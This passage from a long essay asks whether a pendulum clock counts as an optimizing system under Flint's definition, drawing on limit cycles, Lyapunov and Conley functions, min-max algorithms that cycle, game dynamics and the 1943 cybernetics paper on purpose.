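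One reader of Flint's essay took a related difficulty further. He suggested that one could add dummy dimensions to the state of any system, meaning extra variables that affect nothing and that the rules set to zero at every step. The basin can then be made as large as one likes while the target set stays the same size. Adding ten such on/off variables to the van der Pol circuit multiplies the ratio of basin to target set by 1,024 and raises the circuit's score from 5.3 bits to 15.3. His less contrived example was a program that keeps setting a variable to zero, which seems to optimize more powerfully the larger the variable is. He thought one might require the simplest adequate description of the system's states, but doubted that this would entirely remove the dependence on the observer's assumptions.

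The Game of Life researchers ran into the same problem. A live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step, so any finite pattern "recovers" when someone adds a lone cell far away from it. For similar reasons, they had at first listed the empty board as an optimizing system, but they withdrew the claim when they saw that it would admit every finite pattern, including a blinker, which is destroyed by deleting a single cell. A physical clock has dummy dimensions too. Its case vibrates briefly after a knock and its gears warm and cool, and a description that included these details would add bits unrelated to the swing.

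Scores are still comparable when the state space, the starting region and the tolerance are the same. The ten switches raise the dead circuit's score from 12.6 to 22.6 bits, and the live circuit still scores 7.3 bits lower.

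## Whether counting clocks as optimizing systems is a mistake

A running clock meets Flint's definition, provided that someone supplies the power or sets a time limit. Many people would take this as evidence against the definition. Their argument has two premises:

1. Flint's definition counts a running clock as an optimizing system.
2. A clock does not optimize anything.

If clocks meet the definition but do not optimize, the definition is too broad. A defender can read the word "target" strictly enough to exclude clocks, or insist that clocks do optimize. A critic can accept that the definition is too broad and look for an extra condition that clocks fail.

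### A stricter reading of "target"

*The ground of optimization* defines the target configuration set as whatever set of states the system tends towards, so a clock can have a target even though nothing in it aims at a 3° swing, as the everyday sense of "target" would require. Flint considers the objection that a tree has no intention of growing to full size, but he sets the question of intentions aside and counts the tree anyway. Requiring intentions would also make the definition useless for explaining goals.

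Another strict reading would require the system to come to rest in its target. This contradicts Flint's remark on limit cycles, and even without that remark, it is unlikely to satisfy people who object to counting clocks. It would exclude a running clock but include one whose weight has run out, because its pendulum settles into a single state. It would also exclude the van der Pol circuit but include the dead circuit with an ordinary resistor.

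Any rule that excludes clocks because their motion repeats would also exclude many thermostats. A simple thermostat switches the heater on when the room is slightly too cold and off when it is slightly too warm, so the temperature keeps rising and falling within a narrow range.

### Flint's exchange with Chantiel

A commenter named Chantiel told Flint that just about anything could count as an optimizer under his definition. For example, leaves turn into dirt from almost any starting condition, people grow wrinkled, and hot rocks cool to air temperature. A program that shows a welcome message only on its first run tends towards not showing it.

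Chantiel also questioned Flint's claim that a billiard table is not an optimizing system. Flint had excluded it because moving one ball changes where all the balls come to rest. But if the target set contains every arrangement in which the balls are still, the table reaches it however often someone moves a ball. Flint agreed that the table qualifies in that sense, just as a ball rolling down a hill does. He added that the whole point of his essay was to get past the idea that optimization needs an agent and a separate thing that it optimizes.

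When another commenter asked about a black hole in the middle of a galaxy, he said that it would also qualify as an optimizing system, as would a large planet that pulls in smaller ones. He also accepted a container built to evaporate any water in it and condense it in the middle, though he said the container had nothing resembling agency. A clock is no stranger than these examples, so on his view the second premise of the argument is false.

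Even if people can choose the target set this freely, the definition still excludes some systems. A frictionless pendulum fails it for every choice of target, because the pendulum can stay in a set of states only if it started there.

In *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* (2025), a survey of mathematical frameworks for change over time, Altair suggests that nothing can optimize a system's state if the system's dynamics necessarily mix up all its states. He also says that defining optimization through attractors requires a state space with a topology, which gives terms like "convergence" a meaning. One of his standard examples is a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. The phase of an undisturbed clock can behave like this when sampled at regular intervals. Any range of phases keeps its length as it moves round the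 cycle, so the phases don't converge. The size of a pendulum's swing does converge, so the same pendulum has one variable that fits the attractor definition and one that doesn't.

### Whether entropy excludes a clock

Flint did not accept all of Chantiel's examples. He replied that rotting and ageing increase entropy, so their target sets are almost as large as the set of all configurations, as in his example of the universe as a whole. He argued similarly about the rock that if one picks a temperature at random for every particle in the rock and the air, the average temperatures of the two will almost certainly be very close.

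This reply does not exclude a running clock. Take a pendulum one metre long with a bob of one kilogram. When it swings 3° to each side, its energy is

E = ½mgLθ² ≈ 0.013 joules,

where m is the mass of the bob, g the acceleration of gravity, L the length of the pendulum and θ the swing in radians. If this energy spread through the room as heat, the number of microscopic arrangements would grow by a factor of about e^(E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature E/kT is about 3.3 × 10¹⁸. Arrangements in which the pendulum has its usual swing are therefore an extremely small fraction of those with the same total energy, whereas the rotten states of a leaf are nearly all of its states.

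The two directions of recovery also differ. A swing that starts at 5° shrinks because its extra energy turns into heat, much as the rock loses heat to the air. But a swing that starts at 2.5° grows to 3°, which adds about 0.004 joules to the orderly motion of a single object. The falling weight provides this energy and makes up for friction. At a Q of 10,000, the pendulum turns about 2.6 joules into heat in a week, or 190 times the energy it holds at any moment. Entropy in the room rises throughout, even though the swing stays within a narrow range.

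Flint could exclude the clock by ruling out every system that increases the entropy of its surroundings. But Chantiel pointed out that this rule would also exclude humans and robots, because they give off heat whenever they do work. It would therefore exclude Flint's own example of a team building a house.

The entropy reply also creates a problem for the ball in a valley, which Flint uses as a standard example of an optimizing system. Another commenter noted that a fixed amount of energy can make a ball move in few ways, but can warm the ball and the ground in vastly more. If one counts microscopic arrangements, the ball resting at the bottom has a large target, like the rotten leaf, and only the clock has a small one. If one counts only positions and speeds, both the ball and the clock have small targets. But then there seems to be no reason not to describe the rock by its temperature alone,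 which would give it a small target too. Flint seems to count one way for the leaf and the rock and another way for the ball.

Chantiel then offered three cases meant not to depend on entropy: a leaf that turns yellow as it dries in the sun, a knife that gets blunter with use, and a spaceship leaving Earth. Flint's reply probably covers these better than Chantiel thought. The leaf's water spreads into a much larger volume of air, the metal of an edge has far more worn arrangements than sharp ones, and almost all of space is far from Earth. The clock is harder for the entropy reply to explain than any of these, because its target remains small even if one counts every particle.

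### Attractors as boring optimization

Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, lists "attractors as boring optimization" among the difficult cases on its wiki page *Defining optimization*. Most attempts at a definition count every path that starts in a basin of attraction, although people are interested in optimization because it seems unusual, surprising or impressive. Dovetail chooses to "bite this bullet" and say that attractors represent optimizers, but that agents are the more interesting class. Another Dovetail page, *Optimization*, contrasts an agent with a ball rolling into a valley and says that only the agent is "trying" to bring about the change.

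Comparing the clock with Flint's square-root program supports this position. The program uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a number a small step in the direction that makes some error smaller. In the simple model of the escapement, the pendulum's energy changes from one cycle to the next by

E(n+1) = rE(n) + e = E(n) − (1 − r)(E(n) − E*).

The right-hand side is exactly a step of gradient descent on the error ½(E − E*)², with a step size of 1 − r, or about 0.061 at a Q of 100. Anyone who says the program optimizes and the clock doesn't must therefore point to some difference other than how the numbers change. One such difference is that a programmer can make the program find a different root by changing one character.

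Dovetail also separates two words that the argument about clocks tends to confuse. An "optimizing system" is a whole system whose states move up some ordering, while an "optimizer" is a particular region of the system that one can credit with the movement. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of the wiki, warns that an optimizing system may contain no optimizer at all. (The remark that attractors represent "optimizers" uses the word more loosely.)

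A clock seems to be an optimizing system without an optimizer. The escapement adds energy even when the swing is too wide, and only friction narrows it, so neither part produces a 3° swing by itself. This may explain some of the resistance to counting clocks as optimizing systems, since people who hear that a clock optimizes may look for a part that does the optimizing and not find one.

One of Flint's readers proposed a test that would still pick out a part. An object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for the task's target. By this test, the escapement and its weight solve the task of keeping a bare pendulum swinging at 3°. The reader wanted to apply the test only to interesting tasks, such as building a chair, and not to getting air molecules into a particular arrangement. But people cared enough about a steady swing to spend centuries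 improving clocks. Whether a task is interesting or an attractor is boring depends on who is judging. Dovetail's remark explains why researchers spend little time on clocks, but it does not identify a physical difference between clocks and agents.

### A definition that leaves clocks out

Chantiel preferred to narrow the definition. *A new definition of optimizer* (2021) lists other things that Flint's definition wrongly includes: a toaster left on until the bread burns, a rocket that uses up its fuel, two chemicals that react until only their product remains, and an animal starving in a place without food. The animal's body fat falls towards zero from any starting weight, so it counts as an optimizer for low weight under the definition, even though it is desperate to eat.

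People think of animals, unlike toasters, as pursuing goals. The starving animal is a counterexample because the definition assigns it the wrong goal. Clocks have the same problem, since a clock that nobody winds tends towards being stopped. Assuming an outside source of power, as Flint suggests, helps in both cases, because a wound clock keeps running and a fed animal does not waste away.

Chantiel's own proposal defines an optimizer as something that can score highly on at least one objective function, which gives each outcome a score, "for a reason that generalizes". The reason generalizes if understanding how the thing works would help someone build or understand systems that score highly on a very wide variety of other functions. To make this more precise, Chantiel suggests explaining the mechanism to a system of limited intelligence that could not have invented it. If that system can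 then make optimizers for other purposes, the original counts as an optimizer.

In Chantiel's view, a toaster fails the test because its mechanism is of no use for general goals. A clock's mechanism is a little more widely useful. The swing settles to a steady size because the energy lost grows faster with the swing than the energy supplied does, and the same kind of explanation applies to the water level in a leaking bucket under a running tap. Someone who understood this mechanism could build devices that hold many other quantities steady, but it wouldn't help them build one that writes software or plans a journey. The clock probably fails too, though that depends on how wide a variety of functions Chantiel requires.

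Chantiel and Dovetail disagree about more than words, because Chantiel's class of optimizers is not a narrower class inside Flint's. Chantiel dropped an earlier requirement that an optimizer score well, in order to include people whose plans backfire, such as someone who starts a war to improve the world and makes it much worse. Such a person need not converge on any target. Chantiel also imagines an alien drone that conquers planets purely by reflex. The drone is not an optimizer in Chantiel's sense, but it meets Flint's definition if it keeps succeeding despite resistance.

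### Two complaints and what a definition is for

The premise that a clock does not optimize anything can mean that it doesn't pursue a goal, or that what happens to its swing isn't optimization even in a sense that requires no goal. Only the second meaning contradicts Flint, because he claims that goal-directed agents are a subset of optimizing systems and gives a tree as an example of an optimizing system that is not an agent. In the exchange about black holes, he also conceded that his definition is not yet a good definition of agency.

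A critic who makes the other complaint needs a reason to deny that clocks optimize that doesn't rely on their lacking goals. One such reason is that "optimize" usually means making something as good as possible, and a 3° swing is better than a 4° swing only to the clock's owner. But the same reason applies to the ball in the valley and perhaps the tree. One of Flint's readers found the word loaded because his definition has no connotation of "best" or even "better". This is a fair criticism of the name, but it doesn't show that the things Flint groups together have nothing important in common.

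Flint claims too much when he calls optimizing systems a "specific class of intelligent systems" that deserve special attention because they could reshape the world. A clock is not intelligent and will not reshape the world. A reader asked whether thermostats would have to count as AI systems, and a reviewer observed that a tree, Flint's example of an optimizing system that is not an agent, is not an AI system either. Flint can fix this without changing the definition by saying that some intelligent systems are also optimizing systems.

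Whether including clocks matters beyond that depends on what the definition is for. Flint wanted to study whole physical systems without first dividing them into an agent and its environment. Clocks are useful for this because their mechanics are known in detail and nobody is tempted to explain them by hidden intentions. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks whether optimizing systems can be classified, perhaps into more and less dangerous types. Such a classification has to include the harmless types too.

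Chantiel wanted to use a definition of optimization for a different purpose, detecting mesa-optimization, in which a program produced by training runs its own optimization process. A detector that used Flint's definition alone would produce far too many false positives. Almost every computer times its operations with a quartz oscillator, which is self-sustained, so the detector would flag the machine before examining the program. Another reader worried about false positives within the program, since the average size of a neural network's weights might settle into a narrow range for unimportant reasons.

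The reviewer raised a similar concern about risk. If "optimization risk" covers everything that converges, it includes pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, and these need very different solutions. The reviewer's remedy was to define agency as optimization plus learning. Chantiel doubted that whether something counts as an optimizer matters much even for safety, since the reflex-driven drone would be just as dangerous without counting as one.

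Flint's idea that optimization comes in degrees partly addresses the complaint about the word "optimization". He describes a continuous range from a ball in a valley, which recovers from few kinds of disturbance, to a robot that pushes the ball past barriers. A clock would be near the ball's end of this range, so he can say that it optimizes weakly.

But degrees of robustness do not separate agents from everything else. The idealized van der Pol circuit recovers from any disturbance that does not leave it exactly at rest, while a clock stops if its swing becomes too small. Yet the circuit is no closer than the clock to being an agent. A reader gave the example of a metal bar, whose temperature evens out even after someone cuts a piece off, whereas deleting a tiny piece of an AI's computer could disable the AI completely. Flint says that adding the robot creates new ways for the system to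 fail, since changing a single bit of the robot's memory may stop it. To rank the robot above the bar, he would have to give more weight to disturbances in the robot's surroundings than to damage inside it, which requires the division between agent and environment that he had hoped to avoid.

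## Whether a limit cycle implies an objective

A critic who wants to exclude clocks could also require an optimizing system to have some quantity that improves as it runs. Flint's square-root program has one, because its error (x² − 2)² shrinks at each step. The requirement also fits mathematical practice, since Wilson observes in *Lyapunov Arguments in Optimization* that essentially all convergence proofs for optimization algorithms show that some function decreases. But the pendulum of a running clock returns to the same angle and speed every two seconds, so no function of its state can be lower at the end of a cycle than at the start.

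### Why nothing can go downhill in a circle

For one class of systems, this argument is a proof. A gradient flow is a system that always moves in the direction in which some function f falls most steeply, at a speed equal to the slope:

z' = −∇f(z),

where z is the state and ∇f, the gradient, points straight uphill and is as long as the slope is steep. Along any motion, f changes at the rate −|∇f|², which is negative wherever there is a slope. Suppose a gradient flow had a closed orbit. After one round the state is back where it began, so the total change in f is zero. But f never rises on the way, so it can't have fallen anywhere either, and the slope must be zero at every point of the orbit. A gradient flow doesn't move where the slope is zero, so the supposed orbit is just a single state at rest.

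This proof also works if the system moves downhill in a direction other than the steepest, provided that f falls everywhere except at states of rest. *A puzzle on the existence of Lyapunov functions for Limit cycle system* (2019) cites a standard textbook for this result and remarks that it concerns only functions designed for fixed points. An oscillator needs a function that can stay constant while the system is moving.

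### A function for the van der Pol oscillator

The amplitude law for the van der Pol circuit, r' = (m/2) r (1 − r²/4), leads to such a function. Let V = (r² − 4)². It is zero on the limit cycle, where r = 2, and positive everywhere else. By the chain rule,

V' = 2(r² − 4) · 2r · r' = −(m/2) r² (r² − 4)².

This is negative at every amplitude except 2 and 0, where 0 is the circuit's unstable state of rest. With m = 0.1, if an oscillation starts at amplitude 4, V drops from 144 to 2.3 after 10 units of time and to 0.0004 after 50. If it starts at 0.5, V falls from 14.1 to 11.5 after 10 units and to 0.13 after 50.

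Over the plane of x and x', V is shaped like a Mexican hat, with a hill in the middle, a circular trough around it and a slope rising outside the trough. The amplitude r follows a gradient flow, since r' equals minus the slope of mV/32. The phase advances at a steady rate and doesn't affect V. The state therefore circles the center as it moves downhill, and when it reaches the trough only the circular motion remains.

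Zhu, Yin and Ao (2004), in *Limit Cycle and Conserved Dynamics*, compare the sideways part to the magnetic force on a moving charge, which changes the charge's direction but not its energy. They constructed a limit cycle of this kind to refute a claim from neural network research that a system with a periodic attractor cannot have a potential function. They agree that a pure gradient flow has no limit cycles, and attribute this to its lack of a sideways force.

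The amplitude law describes only the average over a cycle, so V can briefly rise in the full van der Pol equation. When the state is just outside the cycle and x is between −1 and 1, the negative damping pushes it further out before the rest of the cycle brings it back. Nobody has found a simple formula that falls at every instant for the standard equation, although *Exact Mapping Noisy van der Pol Type Oscillator onto Quasi-symplectic Dynamics* (2012) gives one for a modified version.

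In *Universal Construction of Generalized Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Tu (2026) trained a neural network to assign a height to every state, with a penalty wherever the height would increase along the motion. The training used only the system's equations, not recorded trajectories. For a van der Pol oscillator with m = 1.5, whose limit cycle is far from circular, the network produced a landscape with the cycle in its valley. The height fell along the motion everywhere except near the cycle and the state of rest, where it was almost constant. This is not a proof, because the training checks only a sample of states. But Tu also tested the method on a simpler oscillator for which an exact height function is known. That function is V, rescaled and shifted by a constant, and the network's landscape matched it closely.

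### Why every attractor has such a function

The van der Pol oscillator is one example of a general result. In the 1890s Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations, by finding a function that decreases along its motions. Converse Lyapunov theorems, which Kellett (2015) surveys in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, start from a system known to be stable and establish that such a function exists. *Attractors of Local Semiflows on Topological Spaces* (2015) proves a version for attractors in general, under mild conditions, and *Smooth Morse-Lyapunov Functions and Morse Theory of Strong Attractors* (2010) shows that the function can be smooth.

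One way to build such a function is to add up the system's distance from its attractor at every moment from now on. The total falls over time because past distances drop out of it. In the clock's energy map, if a knock leaves the pendulum with an excess energy D, the excess in later cycles is rD, r²D and so on. The sum, including D, is D/(1 − r), or about 16.4D at a Q of 100. One cycle later, the sum is smaller by D because the first term has dropped out.

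Anyone who builds a function this way must already know where the system will end up. The function summarizes the convergence, so it cannot be evidence that the system does more than converge.

A 1978 result by the mathematician Charles Conley covers the whole state space, including all its attractors. It uses a broad notion of returning to a state, called chain recurrence. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) explains this notion with a story in which Alice simulates a system on a computer that makes small rounding errors, and Bob, a demon inside the machine, chooses the errors. A state is chain recurrent if Bob can always bring the simulation back to it, no matter how accurate Alice's computer is.

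Every state on the van der Pol limit cycle is chain recurrent because it returns to itself even without errors. A state with amplitude 3 is not, because its amplitude shrinks towards 2 and small enough errors cannot push it back up. Conley proved that any system with a bounded state space has a function that decreases along every motion outside the chain recurrent states and is constant on each connected group of them. V is such a function for the averaged oscillator, with the value 0 on the cycle and 16 at rest.

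Conley's theorem also applies to the frictionless pendulum, but the function it gives there is constant. The pendulum returns to each of its states by itself, and Bob can also move it gradually from one ellipse to the next, outwards or inwards, so all its states belong to one connected group. The clock, unlike the frictionless pendulum, has a function that falls as it approaches its usual swing. Flint's definition had already made the same distinction between them.

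A function that decreases whenever a system moves doesn't ensure that the system stays near the function's minimum if small jumps are also allowed. Papadimitriou and Piliouras repeat an example of Conley's in which the states form a square. Every point on the edge is at rest, and every point inside moves straight down. Height falls along every motion, but small jumps can take the state onto the bottom edge, around the side to the top, and back into the square above its starting point.

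So we can't distinguish an optimizer from an oscillator by checking whether a decreasing function exists. We also can't infer much from such a function about what the supposed optimizer prefers. As Tu notes, applying any increasing function to a suitable landscape gives another one, and other suitable landscapes rank the states differently. For the averaged van der Pol oscillator, V and the distance |r − 2| both fall along every motion off the cycle, unless the circuit is exactly at rest. But V ranks an amplitude of 0.5 slightly better than one of 2.8 (14.1 against 14.7), while |r − 2| ranks it much worse (1.5 against 0.8). Altair's measure can't score states without a ranking of them, and the oscillator's motion doesn't determine which ranking to use.

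### Requiring the system to use the function

The behaviour of the square-root program leaves the same choice open, because a number approaching 1.414 is consistent with reducing either (x² − 2)² or |x − √2|. The code favours (x² − 2)², since it calculates the slope of that function and steps the other way. One could therefore require an optimizing system to represent its function internally, or at least to use it.

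Tu's experiment contains an example on each side of this distinction. During training, a computer repeatedly calculated the penalty and adjusted the network to reduce it, so the training process both represented the penalty and used it. The resulting landscape describes the oscillator, but a physical van der Pol circuit has no component that tracks or uses its height in that landscape.

The requirement therefore excludes the oscillator, but it is hard to say what counts as representing a function. The square-root program needs only the slope of the error, 4x(x² − 2), not the error itself. A programmer can also simplify the algebra so that the slope no longer appears. The clock's energy map is itself a step of gradient descent, so one program might store the usual energy E* and step down the slope of ½(E − E*)², while another multiplies E by 0.939 and adds a constant. Both produce the same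 numbers, but only the first contains anything that looks like an objective.

A weaker condition is that the system must "use" a function. A ball sinking through thick syrup to the bottom of a bowl is pushed by a force equal to the slope of its potential energy, so in a sense it uses a function without representing it. The clock has no physical force equal to the slope of its swing error. Under this condition, the ball would optimize and the clock would not, which is unlikely to be what a critic of Flint intended.

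Someone looking for programs that run their own search, as Chantiel was, may still want a requirement of this kind and may accept that it treats two programs with the same output differently. But the definition would no longer be based on convergence. Flint's tree would probably fail the requirement along with the clock, and an investigator would have to examine a system's internal workings to find out whether it optimizes.

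### A steady swing and the right time

Clocks have an objective in one ordinary sense, since their makers want them to show the right time, which means keeping d, the error of the dial, close to zero. When a clock recovers from a knock, a different quantity improves. The clock does nothing to bring d toward zero, and if it runs slightly fast or slow, the error eventually grows without limit.

A pendulum clock can settle reliably into a steady swing and still keep poor time. If thick oil shrinks the swing from 3° to 2.1°, the pendulum settles at its new size as reliably as it did at the old one. But narrow swings take less time than wide ones, and this effect alone makes the clock gain about 7.4 seconds a day, or almost four minutes a month.

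A steady swing is still useful to the maker because it keeps the clock's rate steady, which limits how quickly d changes. The clock needs an external reference to correct an existing error.

Suppose a second, accurate pendulum gives the clock's pendulum a faint push at the same point in each of its own two-second cycles. If someone delays the clock's pendulum by half a second, the pushes gradually bring it back into step. But the pushes carry information only about the position within a cycle. After a delay of a second and a half, the shortest way back into step is to lose another half-second, which leaves the clock permanently two seconds slow. If someone moves the hands ten minutes forward, the pushes don't correct the error, because ten minutes is exactly 300 cycles and the pendulums are still in step.

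A signal that gives the time of day can correct the hands as well. Say that it removes half of the dial's error once a day, from the clock with thick oil. Just before each correction the error is

d(n+1) = ½ d(n) + 7.4 seconds,

which settles at 14.8 seconds. If someone now moves the hands ten minutes forward, the extra error halves every day and is under a second after ten days. This clock does converge on a time close to the right one, and the square of d − 14.8 falls as it does so. Strictly, what it converges on is the reference. If the reference is an hour wrong, the clock becomes an hour wrong too, just as reliably.

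A device's purpose is thus a fact about the people who made or use it, and the device converges on that purpose only if they build in something that corrects departures from it. An ordinary clock is meant to show the right time, but nothing in it corrects a wrong one. A flickering candle bundle may have a limit cycle even though it has no purpose. Someone who tried to infer a pendulum clock's purpose by knocking it and watching what recovered would conclude that it was made to swing a pendulum through 3° rather than to tell the time.

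### When an algorithm settles on the wrong thing

Designers of optimization algorithms can face the same mismatch. It rarely appears in ordinary minimization, because an algorithm that follows the slope of a function downhill can settle only where the slope is zero. It appears more often in min-max problems, where one player chooses x to make a function Φ(x, y) small and an opponent chooses y to make it large. A solution is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by moving alone. Training a generative adversarial network is a min-max problem in which one neural network learns to produce images, for example, and another learns to tell them from real ones.

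In the simplest method, x moves down the slope of Φ in x, and y moves up the slope of Φ in y. For Φ = xy this gives x' = −y and y' = x, which are the equations of a frictionless pendulum making small swings. The state circles the solution at (0, 0) forever. One better method, the extra-gradient method, takes a trial step, measures the slopes there and uses them for the real step. Without noise in the slopes, it spirals in to (0, 0).

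Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, asked whether such improvements help in general. They proved that a wide family of algorithms, the extra-gradient method among them, follows the same underlying flow in the long run if the steps shrink suitably. If that flow has an attractor, an algorithm that starts close enough with small enough steps converges to it with a probability as near to 1 as one likes. The attractor doesn't have to contain a solution. Their simplest example adds a small term to the previous problem:

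Φ = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴).

The flow is now x' = −y and y' = x + ε(y − y³). Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives y'' − ε(1 − 3y²)y' + y = 0. With u = √3 y, this becomes

u'' − ε(1 − u²)u' + u = 0,

which is van der Pol's equation with ε in place of m. The amplitude of 2 in u corresponds to 2/√3, or about 1.15, in the original variables, and this is where Hsieh and colleagues locate the limit cycle by a different method. The algorithms go round the same loop as the current in van der Pol's circuit.

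This problem has no solution for the algorithms to find. Both slopes are zero only at (0, 0), and the player who chooses y can do better by moving away from that point. A second example has a stable solution near x = 0.08 and y = 0.4, so an algorithm that starts close to it will find it. But an unstable limit cycle surrounds the solution and repels trajectories on both sides, and a second limit cycle further out attracts them. An algorithm that starts outside the inner cycle is very unlikely to reach the solution.

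Hsieh and colleagues tried several standard remedies on these examples. Averaging all the states visited so far made the algorithm stop, but at a point that was not a solution. Methods that also use the curvature of Φ had similar trouble, as did Adam, a popular algorithm that adapts its step size. The examples have only two variables and were chosen to make the difficulty visible. Hsieh and colleagues warned that "convergence does not imply optimality", but they did not claim that the algorithms always fail. Whether limit cycles of this kind occur in the training of large networks was an open question.

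By Flint's definition, an algorithm caught in this way is an optimizing system whose target is the cycle. It even improves a quantity, since the proof uses Conley's theorem to obtain an energy function that decreases towards any attractor, whether or not the attractor contains a solution. The cycle counts as a failure because the people who set the problem defined a solution in terms of Φ before anyone ran the algorithm.

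### Cycles as the outcome of a game

Game theorists have drawn a different conclusion from the same behaviour. Their standard prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly random ones, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. But if each player gradually shifts towards whichever choice has been doing better than average, a rule called replicator dynamics, their probabilities circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

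Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that for some games, no continuous rule based only on the players' current strategies leads them to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Their main example is a degenerate variant of rock-paper-scissors. For nondegenerate games they found rules that converge, but computing those rules can take exponentially long. The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance, some of which reach approximate equilibria.

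In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras argue that this is a problem for the Nash equilibrium, not for the dynamics. If a game is like an experiment, they say, its outcome should be whatever the players end up doing. They propose that a state is an outcome if it keeps recurring, even after someone has "jolted" the system a little. This condition is close to Flint's clause about perturbations. Under this definition, Conley's theorem provides a function that decreases until the players reach an outcome. Papadimitriou and Piliouras conclude that every game is a potential game, meaning one in which play steadily decreases a single function. *α-Rank*, a method for evaluating several interacting agents, builds on the same idea.

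The drawback is that the outcome can be very uninformative. The cycles in Matching Pennies lie side by side like those of a frictionless pendulum, so every state is chain recurrent, the landscape is flat, and any pair of strategies counts as an outcome. Papadimitriou and Piliouras show that this happens in all two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and some equilibrium gives every choice a positive probability, and they take this as a sign that play in such games really is unpredictable. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) points out that the whole strategy space would satisfy its formal criteria for a solution in any game, but would be of little use. A limit cycle suits the proposal better because it is a small set that the players return to.

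Defenders of the Nash equilibrium can reply that the players' average behaviour in Matching Pennies approaches the equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras answer that an experimenter wants to know what the players actually do. A swinging pendulum's average position is similarly straight down, although the pendulum moves fastest there and never stops at that point.

Van der Pol's equation can be reproduced by a min-max problem. If two people played that problem as a game, adjusting their choices using the same slopes as the algorithm, Papadimitriou and Piliouras would count the limit cycle as the game's outcome. But an engineer who ran the algorithm to find a pair of choices that neither side would abandon would have to report that it had found none.

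## Final conditions and feedback in theories of purposive behaviour

The question of whether a repeating motion can be a machine's goal predates Flint's definition. It came up during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on devices that aim anti-aircraft guns. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they wanted to make purpose scientifically respectable by defining it by what a thing does, regardless of its parts. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The paper argues that although people design clocks for a purpose, a clock's own performance is merely orderly, because "there is no specific final condition toward which the movement of the clock strives".

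### A clock, a torpedo and a gun

In this paper, "behaviour" means any externally detectable change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, even if it stored that energy earlier. Otherwise it is passive, like the motion of a thrown stone, which gets all its energy from the throw. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

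Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal guide it along the way. A cat chasing a mouse keeps correcting its course. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also calls the chase predictive, because the cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, without predicting where it will move. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any correction, so its strike is purposeful but involves no feedback.

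A wound clock is active, since its raised weight stores the energy it will use. But its behaviour counts as purposeless, which Rosenblueth and colleagues also call random, as does that of a roulette wheel. This grouping is odd, because a clock runs so regularly. They admit that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature and leaves a shapeless remainder, which here includes the clock.

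"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives a target-seeking torpedo as an example of an intrinsically purposeful machine. The torpedo uses signals from a ship to detect and reduce errors in its course, and a hit brings it into a definite spatial relation with another object. A gunner can hit the same ship with a gun, but the goal belongs to the gunner, and the gun works just as well when fired at random. Showing the right time is likewise the goal of a clock's owner, and an ordinary clock has no mechanism for correcting its dial when it shows the wrong time.

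### Goals that are never finished

A "final condition" has to include a relation that the object maintains. If "final" meant only "last", the clock would have a final condition, which is to stand still with its weight at the end of its fall, but many of the machines the definition was meant for would not. A thermostat holds a room near one temperature for as long as it has power. Trout hold their place in a current, and bees huddle to keep warm, also without working towards a last moment. Rosenblueth and colleagues discuss a machine that follows a moving light, and remark that continuous feedback is particularly effective when the goal moves.

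Once a theory of purposive behaviour counts maintaining a condition as a goal, there is no good reason to exclude a repeating motion. A drummer who keeps a steady beat is aiming at a cycle and corrects it when it falters. The size of a pendulum's swing is steady in the same way as the temperature of a room, even though the pendulum keeps moving.

The definition can still exclude a solitary clock because it requires a correlation with another object or event, and the size of the swing involves only the clock. But this doesn't work for two clocks on the same wall. Their pendulums settle into swinging in opposite directions, which is a definite correlation in time with another object. The correction even depends on the size of the error. In D'Aniello and Oliveira's equation for the difference in phase, φ(n+1) = φ(n) + ε sin φ(n), let φ(n) = π + δ(n), so that δ is the departure from exact opposition.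 For small departures,

δ(n+1) ≈ (1 − ε) δ(n).

In each cycle, signals from the other clock, in the form of faint knocks, remove a fixed fraction of the error. Taken literally, the definition therefore classifies two otherwise purposeless clocks as purposeful once they hang on the same wall. Avoiding this result would require ruling out the interpretation that the pendulums are directed toward swinging in opposition, but the paper gives no rule for when an interpretation is allowed.

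### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticized the definition as vague, pointing out that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". Two things are ordinarily called correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, but in a more precise sense the relation has to be constant, as it is between the hands of a clock, one of Taylor's examples.

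Neither sense of "correlation" excludes clocks. If any mutual relation will do, then a clock that runs down just as the church bells ring for noon has reached a final condition correlated in time with another event. If the relation must be constant, a clock still qualifies, because its gears keep its two hands in such a relation. Taylor also questioned whether the systems in the paper reach a final condition at all, and doubted that anyone can identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This is a serious difficulty for clocks, because a clock tends towards a steady swing for a week and then towards standing still, and we can't tell from its motion which of these is the goal.

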